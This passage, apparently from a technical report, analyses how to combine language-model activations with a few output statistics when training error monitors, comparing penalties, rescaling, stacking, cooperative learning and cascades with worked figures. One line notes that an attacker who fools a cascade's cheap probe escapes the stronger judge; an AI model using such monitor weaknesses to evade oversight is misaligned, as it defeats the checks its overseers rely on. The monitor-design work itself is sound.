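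None of the balancing experiments above used a monitor of a language model. The monitor studies described earlier trained forests, ordinary joint classifiers or separate scorers, and did not test Gradient-Blending, gradient modulation, input dropout or multi-objective optimisation. Only the extreme form of separate losses, with no joint loss, resembles an existing monitor, since Li and colleagues fitted each feature group's scorer separately. The predictions below are therefore extrapolated from the update rules.

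**Gradient modulation** would have the least effect. Multiplying the gradient for the activations' weights by a positive number k doesn't move the point where it is zero, so a linear probe with a ridge penalty of strength λ, trained to convergence, is the same with or without modulation. Modulation does change the probe if the software adds the penalty after scaling the gradient, because the activations' effective penalty then becomes λ/k. It can also change an unpenalised probe with more activations than training examples, because the step sizes then affect which of many perfect fits training finds.

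If training stops early, modulation can make a small difference. With two classes, ρ rarely goes much above 2, because the leading group's average probability can't exceed 1 and the other's seldom falls far below 0.5. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, even with α = 1 the monitor still learns from the activations at about a quarter of the normal speed. In the earlier example of a linear monitor, the activations' common signal had 410 times the variance of the output statistic, so the monitor would still learn that signal about 100 times faster than the statistic. The slowdown mainly gives the monitor more steps to learn the statistic before training stops. If memorisation would have stopped training after 100 steps, it might now do so after 400, when the statistic has 33% of its final weight instead of 10%. The AUROC would rise from 0.81 to 0.82.

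**Separate losses and input dropout** can change even a fully trained linear monitor, because they change what training minimises. Suppose the score is w_a·s_a + w_o·s_o, where s_a summarises the activations and s_o the output statistics, both with a variance of 1. Their correlations with the label are c_a and c_o, and their correlation with each other is r. With squared loss, joint training gives

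w_a + r·w_o = c_a and w_o + r·w_a = c_o.

One method adds a separate loss for each group, with weight μ and the same w_a and w_o. This replaces r with r/(1 + μ) in both equations, so the monitor weights the groups as if they overlapped less than they do. As μ grows, r/(1 + μ) approaches zero and each scorer's weight approaches the one it would get if trained alone, which is late fusion. Dropping the activations with probability q changes only the second equation, where r becomes (1 − q)r. The monitor then relies more on the statistics for the signal both groups share and uses the activations to fit what remains.

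The table uses c_a = 0.40, c_o = 0.35 and r = 0.8. On the new task, the activations' score is pure noise, while the output statistics predict as well as before.

| Training | w_a | w_o | AUROC on training task | AUROC on new task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint loss only | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Joint loss plus equal separate losses | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Activations dropped half the time | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

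Both methods lose at most 0.01 on the training task and gain a lot on the new one. The example favours them because the groups overlap heavily and the activations fail completely. It also reduces the activations to a single precomputed score. With 4,096 raw activations and few examples, the activation scorer could still memorise the labels when trained with its own loss, and its noise would remain in the total.

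The separate losses have this effect only if the separate and joint predictions use the same weights. In Gradient-Blending, MMPareto and MIMO, each input has its own extra classifier, and the extra losses influence the joint prediction only through the encoders. A linear probe on frozen activations has no encoders, so these methods would train the extra classifiers without changing the joint one. They could affect a neural monitor with a separate branch for each group.

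Gradient-Blending's weights might also be unstable for such a monitor. Suppose the activation branch lowers held-out loss by 0.15 while its gap between training and held-out loss grows by 0.44, and the branch for the five statistics lowers held-out loss by 0.05 while its gap grows by 0.01. The rule would then weight the statistics branch about 650 times as heavily as the activation branch. With 1,000 held-out answers, chance alone can move a loss by 0.01, and if the statistics branch's gap grew by 0.02 instead, the ratio would fall to about 160 to 1.

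Dropping the activations makes the monitor worse when the groups are useful only in combination. In the earlier example, a statistic that predicts nothing on its own corrects the activations for answer length. Dropping the activations half the time in that example would lower the AUROC from 0.84 to about 0.83. The loss could be larger if the label depends on a more complicated interaction, because the monitor would then learn nothing useful from the steps without activations.

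A neural monitor might also learn to detect when dropout has removed the activations. It could then use the output statistics only on those training steps and keep ignoring them when the activations are present, as they always are in deployment. A good AUROC with the activations removed therefore wouldn't show that dropout had worked. The designer would have to compare monitors trained with and without dropout on held-out answers, giving each monitor both groups of features.

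## Group penalties, rescaling and compression

To get different weights for a linear probe from the same examples, a designer can change the penalty, rescale the features or compress them. Statisticians developed several such methods for medical data, in which a few clinical variables compete with thousands of molecular measurements. Changing the size of the training steps makes little difference once the probe is fully trained.

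### The group lasso

The ordinary lasso drops features one at a time. The group lasso drops a whole group at once by minimising

loss + λ Σ_g √p_g ‖β_g‖,

where p_g is the number of features in group g, β_g is the list of their weights, and ‖β_g‖ is the length of that list (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Because the length isn't squared, the penalty rises at a steady rate as soon as a group's weights leave zero. A group stays out of the model unless it reduces the loss faster than that. A ridge penalty costs almost nothing for tiny weights, so it shrinks groups without removing them.

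Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, give the rule for dropping a group. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss, and with the √p_g weights included, group g gets zero weight when

‖X_gᵀ r_g‖ < λ √p_g.

Here r_g is the part of the labels that the other groups do not explain. X_gᵀ r_g has one number per feature, obtained by multiplying the feature's value by r_g for each training example and summing the results.

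The √p_g weight offsets the advantage that a large group gets from chance. Suppose the labels and features all have variance 1 and no feature is related to the labels. With n examples (500 in the table), each entry of X_gᵀ r_g is then typically about √n in size, and the norm of the whole vector is about √(n·p_g).

| Group | Features | Typical length by chance | √p_g | λ needed to drop the group |
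| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | 4,096 | 1,431 | 64 | 22.4 |
| Output statistics | 5 | 50 | 2.24 | 22.4 |

With the √p_g weights, the same λ removes either group if it is useless. Without them, λ would have to exceed 1,431 to keep out useless activations. At that λ, no set of five statistics could enter the model, because even five perfect copies of the label would only reach a length of √5 × 500, or 1,118. The paper that introduced the group lasso offered both versions and preferred the weighted one, according to *Group Lasso merger for sparse prediction with high-dimensional categorical data* (2021).

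The correction isn't exact, because a small group's chance correlation varies more from sample to sample and so exceeds its threshold by luck more often. If λ is 10% above the value in the table, five useless statistics still enter about 30% of the time, while 4,096 useless and independent activations practically never do. *Group Lasso with Overlaps* (2011), which studies groups that share features, notes that √p_g weights favour smaller groups and that nearly equal weights favour larger ones. *Sparse-Group Boosting with Balanced Selection Frequencies* (2024) instead uses simulation to adjust each group's flexibility until all groups have the same chance of selection when none is related to the outcome.

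### Groups that stay in the model

Passing the test doesn't give a group a useful share of the influence, because the same λ decides which groups stay and how much their weights shrink. If the features within a group are uncorrelated, the group lasso multiplies their unpenalised weights by

1 − λ√p_g / ‖X_gᵀ r_g‖.

Suppose a monitor has 50,000 training examples, and the best combination of activations correlates with the label at 0.40 and the best combination of statistics at 0.35. A λ just large enough to exclude a useless group would cut the activations' weights by about half and the statistics' by 2%. The best cut for the activations would be only about a quarter. A smaller λ would achieve that but would no longer exclude useless groups.

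When the groups overlap, the group lasso can instead favor the activations. Suppose the activations' weight vector already has length 1 because of other signals, and 100 activations with zero weight are copies of one output statistic. Giving the statistic a weight of 0.3 adds √5 × 0.3, or 0.67, to the penalty (in units of λ). Spreading the same weight over the 100 copies adds only 64 × (√(1 + 0.03²) − 1), or 0.03. The group lasso therefore uses the copies and leaves the statistic out. As with ridge regression, this does no harm until the copies stop matching the statistic on a new task.

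The group lasso also keeps every feature in any group it doesn't drop. Friedman and colleagues therefore proposed the sparse group lasso, which adds an ordinary lasso penalty so that single features can drop out too. They warn that the original group lasso algorithm assumes that the features within each group are uncorrelated and equal in size, and that transforming the features to meet this condition changes the problem. With 4,096 activations and 500 examples, no transformation could make all the activations uncorrelated in the sample, so a designer would need their more general algorithm.

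### A separate penalty for each group

A more direct way to set the balance is to give each group its own penalty. For ridge regression, the designer minimises

loss + λ_a‖β_a‖² + λ_o‖β_o‖²,

with λ_a for the activations and λ_o for the output statistics. Boulesteix, De Bin and colleagues (2017), in *IPF-LASSO*, do the same with the lasso. The designer supplies a list of candidate penalties, and cross-validation picks the best combination, as *Accounting for grouped predictor variables or pathways* describes.

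The best ridge penalty for a group of features depends on how much signal each feature carries. If the true weights in group g are random draws with mean zero and variance τ_g², and the labels contain noise with variance σ², the best penalty for that group is σ²/τ_g². A single penalty for both groups is therefore right only if the average activation is as informative as the average output statistic. If the features are independent and on the same scale, the 4,096 activations together would then be about 819 times as informative as the five statistics.

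Dividing each block by the square root of its size rests on a different assumption, that the two groups carry equal total signal. This is much closer to the truth for many monitors. After the division, a common penalty λ acts like a penalty of 4,096λ on the original activations and 5λ on the original statistics, a ratio of 819 to 1 that is ideal when the assumption holds. The method needs no tuning beyond λ.

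The table estimates the effect, in AUROC, for the two groups in the earlier example, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.35. The features are independent, each group's signal is spread evenly over its features, and every monitor uses the best λ for its design.

| Training examples | Activations alone | Statistics alone | Both, common penalty | Both, each block divided by √p_g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
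| 500 | 0.531 | 0.694 | 0.555 | 0.697 |
| 5,000 | 0.593 | 0.701 | 0.658 | 0.725 |
| 50,000 | 0.690 | 0.701 | 0.781 | 0.785 |

With 5,000 examples, the common penalty makes the joint monitor worse than the statistics alone, and block scaling fixes this. The ideal ratio here is 627 rather than 819, but using it would change none of the figures. With 50,000 examples, the choice hardly matters. The gaps would probably be smaller with real activations, which are correlated and therefore harder to use for memorising labels.

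The lasso needs a much smaller correction than ridge regression. With 500 examples, the strongest chance correlation is about 0.17 among 4,096 activations and 0.07 among five statistics. Penalizing the activations about two and a half times as heavily would therefore give both groups the same chance of supplying the first useless feature. Dividing each block by √p_g would make the activations' lasso penalty 29 times as high as the statistics' penalty, which could exclude useful activations.

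### No penalty on the output statistics

The simplest choice is to set λ_o to zero, since five unpenalised features can do little harm. If the activations give an AUROC of 0.80 and the five statistics are useless, fitting the statistics without a penalty on 500 examples lowers the AUROC by about 0.004. Leaving 4,096 activations unpenalised would be far riskier, but if the designer is unsure how much to penalise the statistics, too little is safer than too much.

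Removing the penalty on the statistics doesn't stop the activations from memorising labels, so the designer still has to tune λ_a.

Ha and Vo's multiple-choice features would also need a small change. Their four option probabilities always add up to one, so a linear monitor could adjust their weights and its constant term together without changing any prediction. This means the best weights aren't unique without a penalty. Leaving out one of the four probabilities, or keeping a very small penalty, solves this.

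### Fitting the output statistics first

Priority-Lasso fits the groups in an order the designer chooses. It first fits a lasso to the most trusted group, then holds that model's score fixed, as an offset, while it fits the next group. The second group can therefore explain only what the first left unexplained. Boulesteix and Hothorn (2010), in *Testing the additional predictive value of high-dimensional molecular data*, use a similar procedure to test whether molecular data add anything to clinical variables. They fit the clinical variables by logistic regression, fix the resulting weights, and then fit the molecular data by boosting, which builds a model in many small steps.

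The order in which the groups are fitted matters most when they overlap. In the earlier example of two scores with a correlation of 0.8, joint training gave the activations a weight of 0.33 and the statistics 0.08. Fitting the statistics first gives them 0.35 and leaves 0.12 for the activations. This lowers the AUROC on the training task slightly, from 0.73 to 0.72, but raises it from 0.55 to 0.69 on a new task where the activations' score becomes noise. Cross-validation on the training task would never select this monitor, because its advantage appears only when the data change, so the designer has to decide in advance that output statistics transfer better.

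Fixing the first group's weights can also waste information. In the earlier example, a statistic whose only use is to correct the activations for answer length would get a weight of about zero if it were fitted first. It would keep that weight, so the monitor would stay at an AUROC of 0.80 when 0.84 was possible. Volkmann, De Bin and colleagues (2019) warn in *A plea for taking all available clinical information into account* that the offset method may be suboptimal for prediction, although they use it to measure what molecular data add. CoxBoost, a boosting method for survival data, avoids the problem by leaving the clinical variables unpenalised and updating their weights as molecular variables enter the model.

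### Compressing the activations

A designer can also compress the activations into fewer components before combining them with the output statistics. Suppose 4,096 irrelevant activations become 50 irrelevant components, and one output statistic has an AUROC of 0.70 on its own. With 500 examples and a well-chosen ridge penalty, the joint monitor then reaches an AUROC of about 0.65, compared with 0.52 before compression. The components may also need rescaling, because the first few often have much more variance than any output statistic.

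*MultiModalPFN* (Kim, Song and Kim, 2026) tested the effect of the number of vectors alone in a transformer that combines photographs of skin lesions with patient data, reading both as lists of vectors. Repeating the same 32 image vectors four times added no information but lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 82.4%. The patient data took up 11 vectors, so if every vector received equal attention, the repetition would raise the image's share from 74% to 92%. When the network first pooled the image vectors into 24, the same repetition lowered accuracy only from 84.1% to 83.6%. A ridge probe has a comparable weakness, since repeating each activation four times has the same effect as cutting the penalty on its weight to a quarter.

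Compression doesn't guarantee a good combination. *BioLangFusion* (Mollaysa, Moskalev and colleagues, 2025) joined vectors from models of DNA, RNA and proteins after shortening the DNA vector, because it was much longer than the others and might dominate. The joined vectors still did worse than the best single model on three of five tasks.

Principal component analysis, a common way to compress activations, keeps the directions in which they vary most, and these may have little to do with errors. Choosing directions that predict the labels could instead produce a summary that mostly repeats entropy. Boulesteix and Hothorn describe this problem in molecular data, where a summary built without regard to the clinical variables may mostly repeat them because obvious shared signals obscure subtler new ones. Fitting the summary to what the output statistics fail to predict would avoid this, but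 the summary would then depend on the statistics staying reliable.

The monitor built by Alansari and colleagues compresses its hidden states to a few dozen numbers, yet shuffling the probability features usually changed AUROC very little. With so few hidden-state features, a large imbalance in numbers can't explain this small effect. Alansari and colleagues suggest that the probability features were redundant or noisy.

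### Forests that sample by group

Penalties and rescaling have no direct equivalent in an ordinary decision forest, which is unaffected by the scale of its features. Block forests, the best of the versions that Hornung and Wright tested, instead draw candidate features from each group separately. They also leave out whole groups at random, so the output statistics would still be missing at some splits. The software can include a chosen group at every split, which would prevent this.

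### Results from cancer prognosis

*Prognostic value of cross-omics screening for kidney clear cell renal cancer survival* (Dimitrieva, Schlapbach and Rehrauer, 2016) studied 533 patients with kidney cancer. A model using four clinical variables (sex, age, tumour grade and tumour stage) had a C-index of 0.748 (standard deviation 0.024). The C-index is the counterpart of AUROC for survival times. No model that used only molecular data did as well.

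Adding molecular data to the clinical variables raised the C-index to 0.78 at most. The highest-scoring models used only one or four molecular markers, so the clinical variables were not outnumbered by thousands of features. The gain is probably overstated, because 0.78 is the best test result among models that used different types of data and numbers of markers.

*Large-scale benchmark study of survival prediction methods using multi-omics data*, by Herrmann and colleagues, compared most of the remedies above on 18 types of cancer. Each dataset covered between 35 and 735 patients, with 5 to 11 clinical variables and roughly 90,000 to 103,000 molecular ones. The table gives averages over the datasets.

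| Method | Treatment of the clinical variables | Clinical variables kept | C-index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard survival regression | Used alone | 8 | 0.618 |
| Lasso | Same penalty as the molecular data | 0 | 0.546 |
| IPF-LASSO, two-step version | Separate penalty | 5 | 0.578 |
| Group ridge | Separate penalty | 2 | 0.587 |
| Priority-Lasso | Order estimated from the data | 4 | 0.591 |
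| Priority-Lasso | First and unpenalised | 8 | 0.607 |
| CoxBoost | Same penalty as the molecular data | 0 | 0.552 |
| CoxBoost | Unpenalised | 8 | 0.618 |
| Random forests (two programs) | No special treatment | – | 0.562 and 0.567 |
| Block forest | Sampled by group | – | 0.620 |

The lasso and the ordinary version of CoxBoost kept no clinical variables on average, and their C-indexes were about 0.07 below that of a model using the clinical variables alone. Both clearly underused the clinical variables, since they could have matched that model by leaving out the molecular data. The two versions of CoxBoost differ only in how they treat the clinical variables, so comparing them is the most direct test of a remedy. Removing the penalty on the clinical variables raised the C-index from 0.552 to 0.618, which was only level with the clinical variables alone, so the molecular data added nothing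 on average.

Methods that estimated the balance between the groups from the data recovered less. The datasets had between 14 and 152 deaths, which may be too few to estimate penalties reliably. Priority-Lasso also did better when the researchers put the clinical variables first than when it estimated the order. Knowing in advance which group to trust was therefore more useful here than a flexible method.

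The sparse group lasso was so slow that Herrmann and colleagues could report results for only four small datasets. It did poorly on these, keeping an average of 4,083 features but fewer than two clinical variables. They used the software's default setting, which puts 95% of the weight on the ordinary lasso penalty and only 5% on the group penalty. The result is therefore not evidence against the group lasso itself, but it shows that a method can neglect the small group even when its penalty includes √p_g.

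The differences between the best methods are too small to rank them. Block forest and a model using only the clinical variables had almost the same C-index (p = 0.86). Block forest may also have had a slight advantage, because its developers chose that version partly for its results on data from the same cancer studies. The ranking also depends on the measure. Removing CoxBoost's penalty on the clinical variables improved the integrated Brier score, which measures the error in predicted survival probabilities, only from 0.175 to 0.174.

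Group-aware methods had a higher average C-index than the other methods in 17 of 18 cancer datasets. The exception was low-grade glioma, a brain cancer, where methods that ignored the groups averaged 0.721 and group-aware methods averaged 0.695. On that dataset, the clinical variables alone had a C-index of 0.652, while an ordinary boosting method that gave them no special treatment reached 0.749. Favouring the small group can therefore worsen predictions when the large group predicts better.

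### How output statistics differ from clinical variables

A language model computes its output probabilities from its activations, so output statistics are more likely than clinical variables to repeat information in the larger group, and a monitor may gain less from favouring them. Clinical and molecular data can overlap too. Volkmann and colleagues note that some molecular signatures are little more than surrogates for clinical variables. In one of their two breast cancer datasets, gene readings noticeably improved predictions only when the model contained little or no clinical information.

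The small group was also unusually strong in the cancer studies. On data like a monitor's training data, activations often predict a language model's errors better than output statistics do, so many monitors resemble the glioma dataset more than the average dataset. For these monitors, removing the penalty on the five output statistics is safer than suppressing the activations, because the activations can still contribute as much as the data support.

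The cancer datasets also had hundreds of features for every patient, while a monitor with 4,101 features may have thousands of labelled answers or more. The AUROC estimates above suggest that the harm from a common penalty shrinks quickly as the number of labels grows.

More labels from the same task don't help with distribution shift. The cancer results aren't evidence about it either, because Herrmann and colleagues tested each model on patients from the same dataset as its training patients. The closest equivalent for a monitor would be a test on held-out questions from its training task.

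## Late fusion and stacking

Late fusion trains a separate scorer on each feature group, so the groups don't compete for weight during that training. Separate penalties and rescaling, by contrast, leave both groups in one classifier.

### The procedure

The simplest late fusion averages the two scores, while stacking learns their weights. Ting and Witten (2011), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, describe the steps, which for a monitor would be:

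1. Split the labelled answers at random into ten equal parts.
2. Train scorer A on the activations and scorer B on the output statistics, using nine of the parts, and score the tenth. Do this for each part in turn.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the two scores, s_a and s_o.
4. Retrain both scorers on all the answers, and keep the logistic regression from step 3.

The finished monitor computes

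score = w_a·s_a + w_o·s_o + b.

The second model learns three parameters, however many activations scorer A reads. Its inputs are one score from each group, instead of 4,096 features from one and 5 from the other.

Ting and Witten found that stacking works better when the second model receives each classifier's probabilities rather than only its predicted class. They stacked three kinds of classifier on ten datasets and compared the result with the best single classifier, chosen by cross-validation. A linear combination of probabilities had a lower error on nine datasets and tied on the tenth. When the second model received only predicted classes, it had a lower error on five datasets and a higher error on two.

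### Why the scores must be held out

In step 3, each answer's scores come from scorers trained without its label. If a designer instead skips the folds, trains both scorers on 500 answers, and fits the second model to their scores on the same 500, a lightly penalised probe on 4,096 activations can reproduce all 500 labels exactly. The table shows the effect for the example used earlier to compare penalties, where the activation probe learns very little from 500 answers.

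| Second model fitted to | AUROC of s_a on those answers | AUROC of s_o on those answers | Output statistics' share of influence | Monitor's AUROC on new answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training scores | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0% | 0.53 |
| Held-out scores | 0.53 | 0.69 | 87% | 0.70 |

With training scores, s_a separates the labels perfectly, so the logistic regression can keep reducing its loss by raising w_a, and s_o adds nothing. The five statistics can't memorise 500 labels, so their training score isn't inflated by memorisation and looks worse than s_a. A JuliaAI guide to stacking software gives the same reason for using folds, which is to stop the second model from giving too much weight to models with low training error.

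Milder overfitting does less harm. Suppose the activation scorer has an AUROC of 0.97 on its training answers and 0.80 on new ones, while the statistics score 0.70 on both. The second model then gives the statistics 22% of the influence, when 38% would be best. If the scores have the same spread on both sets of answers, the combined AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.84 with the best weighting.

Labels can also leak into the folds through feature selection. Suppose a designer uses all 500 labels to pick the 300 most correlated of 4,096 irrelevant neurons, and only then splits the data. Those neurons will correlate with the labels by chance even in the held-out part. The held-out scores would have an AUROC above 0.95, although the neurons are useless for predicting the labels of new answers. So the designer has to repeat the selection for each fold, using only the labels outside it.

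### What separate scorers gain and lose

Stacking removes most of the harm that a common penalty did in the earlier example. With 500 training answers, it reaches an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.56 for one ridge regression on all the features. With 5,000 answers, the AUROCs are 0.72 and 0.66, and with 50,000 both are about 0.78. Dividing each block of features by the square root of its size gives nearly the same results as stacking. Neither method can make a noisy activation scorer accurate, so with 500 answers the activations add almost nothing.

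The drawback of late fusion is that each scorer learns without seeing the other group of features. Suppose that high entropy signals an error only on factual questions. On open-ended questions, such as a request for a story idea, many continuations are acceptable, so entropy doesn't help detect errors. The activations show which kind of question the model is answering. The table assumes 100 answers in each cell.

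| Question | High entropy | Low entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | 70% wrong | 10% wrong |
| Open-ended | 40% wrong | 40% wrong |

The overall error rate is 40% for both kinds of question, so an activation scorer that learns only the kind of question does no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. Entropy alone has an AUROC of 0.66, and stacking can't improve on it. The best ranking, with an AUROC of 0.73, puts factual answers with high entropy first, open-ended answers next, and factual answers with low entropy last.

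A linear monitor on the joined features would also get no higher than 0.66, because it adds the same amount for high entropy whatever the question. A forest or neural network could learn the rule. So in this example, late fusion is at a disadvantage only against a non-linear joint classifier.

A stacked monitor can do worse than a linear one in the earlier case, where one statistic tracks answer length and predicts nothing by itself. Giving that statistic weight would not improve scorer B's predictions, so the stacked monitor stays at 0.80 when 0.84 is possible. Giving the second model the activation score and the five raw statistics would fix this, and the model would still have only six inputs.

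### Gating

To recover the rule about factual questions, the second model needs to vary the weight on entropy from question to question. In *Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking*, Sill, Takacs and colleagues (2009) make each score's weight a linear function of extra features. They developed the method for a competition to predict film ratings, where one model might be more reliable for users with many past ratings and another for users with few. It was a key part of the second-place entry.

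In the example above, let f be 1 for a factual question and 0 otherwise, and let h be 1 for high entropy and 0 for low. The log-odds of an error are

−0.41 − 1.79·f + 3.04·f·h.

The weight on entropy is 3.04·f, which is zero for open-ended questions. An ordinary logistic regression can fit the formula because it is linear in f and the product f·h, and the AUROC rises to 0.73.

Getting f is difficult. Scorer A learned to predict errors, and the kind of question doesn't predict errors here, so s_a contains no information about the kind of question. The designer would have to train a second probe to recognise factual questions, or give the model several summaries of the activations and risk overfitting again. Sill and colleagues use a ridge penalty when there are many products. They also mention earlier work that added extra features, including the entropy of the predicted class probabilities,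 to a linear stack and found limited benefit.

A gate can also switch completely between scorers. *From Tokens to Semantics* tested a gate that groups ten sampled answers by meaning. If there are two or more meanings, the gate returns a measure of their spread, such as semantic entropy. If there is only one, semantic entropy is zero, and the gate returns the output of a logistic regression on token probabilities. Single-meaning cases made up 39% to 99% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

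The gate did worse than a classifier that always used both kinds of evidence. That classifier had or shared the highest AUROC of any method in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 3 for the gate. On every dataset, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with that of at least one other method. The classifier pools its inputs, so this comparison is between gating and early fusion. Both kinds of evidence are output statistics, so the result doesn't bear directly on activations.

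One weakness of this gate is that it ranks entropies and error probabilities on the same scale. If nine of ten answers agree, their entropy is 0.33, so the gate ranks that case below one with a single meaning and an error probability of 0.5, even if the first case is more likely to be wrong. Converting both scores to error probabilities on held-out data would avoid this.

### Fitting one group to the other's residual

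A designer can also train the scorers in sequence, as Priority-Lasso does, fitting the second scorer to the residual, which is what the first leaves unexplained. Fitting the output statistics first loses the correction for answer length, as in the earlier example. Fitting the activations first keeps it, because the residual then contains the activations' drift with length, which the statistic that tracks length can predict.

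When the activation probe is fitted first, its residuals again have to come from held-out folds, whose labels it didn't see in training. A probe that has memorised its training labels leaves residuals of zero on those answers, so nothing is left to fit with the output statistics.

### Cooperative learning

Ding, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Learning for Multiview Analysis*, developed a method that runs continuously from early to late fusion. If f_a and f_o are the contributions of the two groups to the prediction of y, cooperative learning minimises the average of

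½(y − f_a − f_o)² + (ρ/2)(f_a − f_o)².

The first term is the usual squared error. The second penalises disagreement between the two groups' predictions, and ρ sets its strength. At ρ = 0 only the first term remains, which is early fusion when the functions are linear. At ρ = 1 the best prediction is the average of the two separate fits, a simple form of late fusion. Cross-validation is used to choose ρ, and values above 1 sometimes work best.

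One way to fit the model is to alternate between the groups. With f_o fixed, the designer fits f_a to

[y − (1 − ρ)·f_o] / (1 + ρ),

then fits f_o in the same way with f_a fixed, and repeats until neither changes. At ρ = 0 this is repeated residual fitting. Each group can have its own type of model, such as a penalised regression for the activations and a small forest for the statistics.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on 53 pregnant women, predicting the time until labour from 1,322 protein and 3,529 metabolite measurements in blood. They trained on 40 of the women, tested on the other 13, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

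| Method | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Proteins alone | 476 |
| Metabolites alone | 381 |
| Early fusion | 406 |
| Late fusion | 493 |
| Cooperative learning | 336 |

Late fusion did worse than either group alone. Combining the two scores could have matched the metabolites alone by giving the proteins no weight, so the problem was how the weights were learned. Forty women is a small sample for estimating even two weights, and the problem would be worse if the weights came from predictions on the training data. The errors also varied a lot between splits, with a standard deviation of 63 for late fusion. Still, separating the groups clearly doesn't guarantee a good combination.

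The agreement penalty suits groups that carry the same signal with different noise. In simulations where the groups were uncorrelated and only one was informative, cooperative learning did worse than a model using that group alone, although a version with separate penalties matched it. In a monitor, activations and output statistics share some of their signal, but their scores should disagree on confident errors that only the activations reveal, and the penalty discourages that disagreement.

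### Evidence from combined scores

The closest evidence on using both activations and output statistics still comes from the cybersecurity monitors that Li, Ma and Wang stacked. Other hybrids provide evidence about combining scores in general.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses two detectors to identify failing AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. One detector is a recurrent network that predicts the next step and raises an alarm when its errors accumulate. The other measures how far each change between steps departs from the changes in healthy runs. Both read the same text, token probabilities and record of actions, and neither reads activations. A logistic regression fitted on held-out scores combines the two detectors.

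Averaged over eight datasets, the hybrid had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.802 for the recurrent network and 0.807 for the distance measure. But on seven of the eight it did no better than the stronger detector for that dataset, and on average it scored 0.014 below the stronger detector. The hybrid's advantage came from avoiding each detector's worst results. The distance measure's share of the weight ranged from 38%, where failures had many steps to develop, to 99%, where they had few, so no fixed share would have suited every dataset.

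Dubey also tried to protect a small group of features. The recurrent detector keeps a separate running total for four token-uncertainty numbers, because averaging them with the dozens of other inputs would dilute a change that affected only them. The alarm uses the largest total. Yet removing the four numbers altogether left the detector's AUROC unchanged in four sets of agent runs, so they added nothing to it even with their own total.

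The feature counts in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) have an imbalance closer to a monitor's. Kang, Chou and colleagues screened for depression in recorded interviews using 24 features of conversational timing, such as pauses and response delays, and 1,024 features from each of two neural encoders, one for the sound of the voice and one for the words. They expected the encoder features to dominate the timing features in a joined vector, so they gave each group its own classifier and averaged the three probabilities with tuned weights.

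The tuned weights were 0.7 for timing, 0.3 for words and 0 for sound. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Inputs | Development set (33 people) | Test set (45 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing alone | 0.746 | 0.631 |
| Words alone | 0.690 | 0.631 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.710 | 0.545 |
| Timing and words, equal weights | 0.738 | 0.650 |
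| All three, tuned weights | 0.804 | 0.669 |

A group of 24 features can therefore receive most of the weight when it enters as one score. The gain from combining scores is less certain, because the tuned system changed only two of the 45 test predictions made from timing alone, and the development figure is optimistic because the weights were tuned on the same 33 people. Kang and colleagues didn't test early fusion, so the experiment doesn't show that a classifier trained on the joined features would have neglected the timing features.

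Combining features sometimes doesn't improve prediction. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained regressions and boosted trees on five uncertainty measures from AI agents doing online research. None of these models predicted failure better than the agent's stated confidence alone at any stage of the task.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a monitor that needs little compute on every case and one that needs more only on selected cases. It can save computation, combine information from the two monitors, or both, but evidence that it saves computation isn't evidence that it combines information.

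Cunningham and colleagues built cascades mainly to save computation. A probe or another cheap classifier screens every prompt, and a large language model judges only those above a threshold. The cost is

C₁ + f·C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the fraction of harmless prompts that reach the second. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the large model and passes 5% of harmless prompts, the total is 5.1% of the cost of running the large model on everything. The best first stages cut costs more than tenfold without much loss of performance.

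The large model's output replaces the probe's score, so the probe doesn't affect the ranking of the prompts it passes on. The cascade still sometimes did slightly better than the large model alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors, since the probe then removes more of the large model's false alarms than of its correct detections. *Activation Monitoring* also found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. The cascade has a security weakness, because an attacker who fools the probe avoids the large model.

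McKenzie and colleagues also combine information, using a cascade that sends the cases with probe scores nearest the median to a language model and then averages the two scores. This beat the probe even when the language model was the weaker of the two, so the cascade must do more than save computation. With the strongest language model, averaging didn't raise the best AUROC. When a language model outperformed the probe, the cascade could typically match it with a half or a third of the compute.

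Selecting cases near the median worked in these tests partly because half the conversations were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary between the classes. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the median case is an ordinary harmless one, and a designer would need to select cases with much higher scores. Plain averaging also assumes the two scores have comparable scales.

These cascades pair probes with monitors that read text. A monitor for wrong answers could instead pair a probe with an output statistic, semantic entropy, and sample ten answers to compute it only when the probe is unsure. Most questions would then need no extra samples. For the rest, the second model could combine the probe's score with the semantic entropy.

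### Weights that fail on a new task

The held-out answers used for stacking usually come from the training task, so they don't show how badly the activation scorer may do on other tasks. The table uses the earlier example of two overlapping scores, where the activation score becomes pure noise on the new task.

| Combination | Output statistics' share of influence | AUROC on training task | AUROC on new task |
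| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistics fitted to the activations' residual | 7% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Stacking | 20% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Cooperative learning, ρ = 1/3 | 42% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Equal weights | 50% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Activations fitted to the statistics' residual | 74% | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The five combinations are within 0.01 of each other on the training task, so it is hard to tell them apart using held-out answers from that task. Stacking picks the weights that are slightly the best there and does badly on the new task. Equal weights do better in this example, but Kang and colleagues' results show the opposite risk, since equal weighting gave a poor scorer as much weight as the others.

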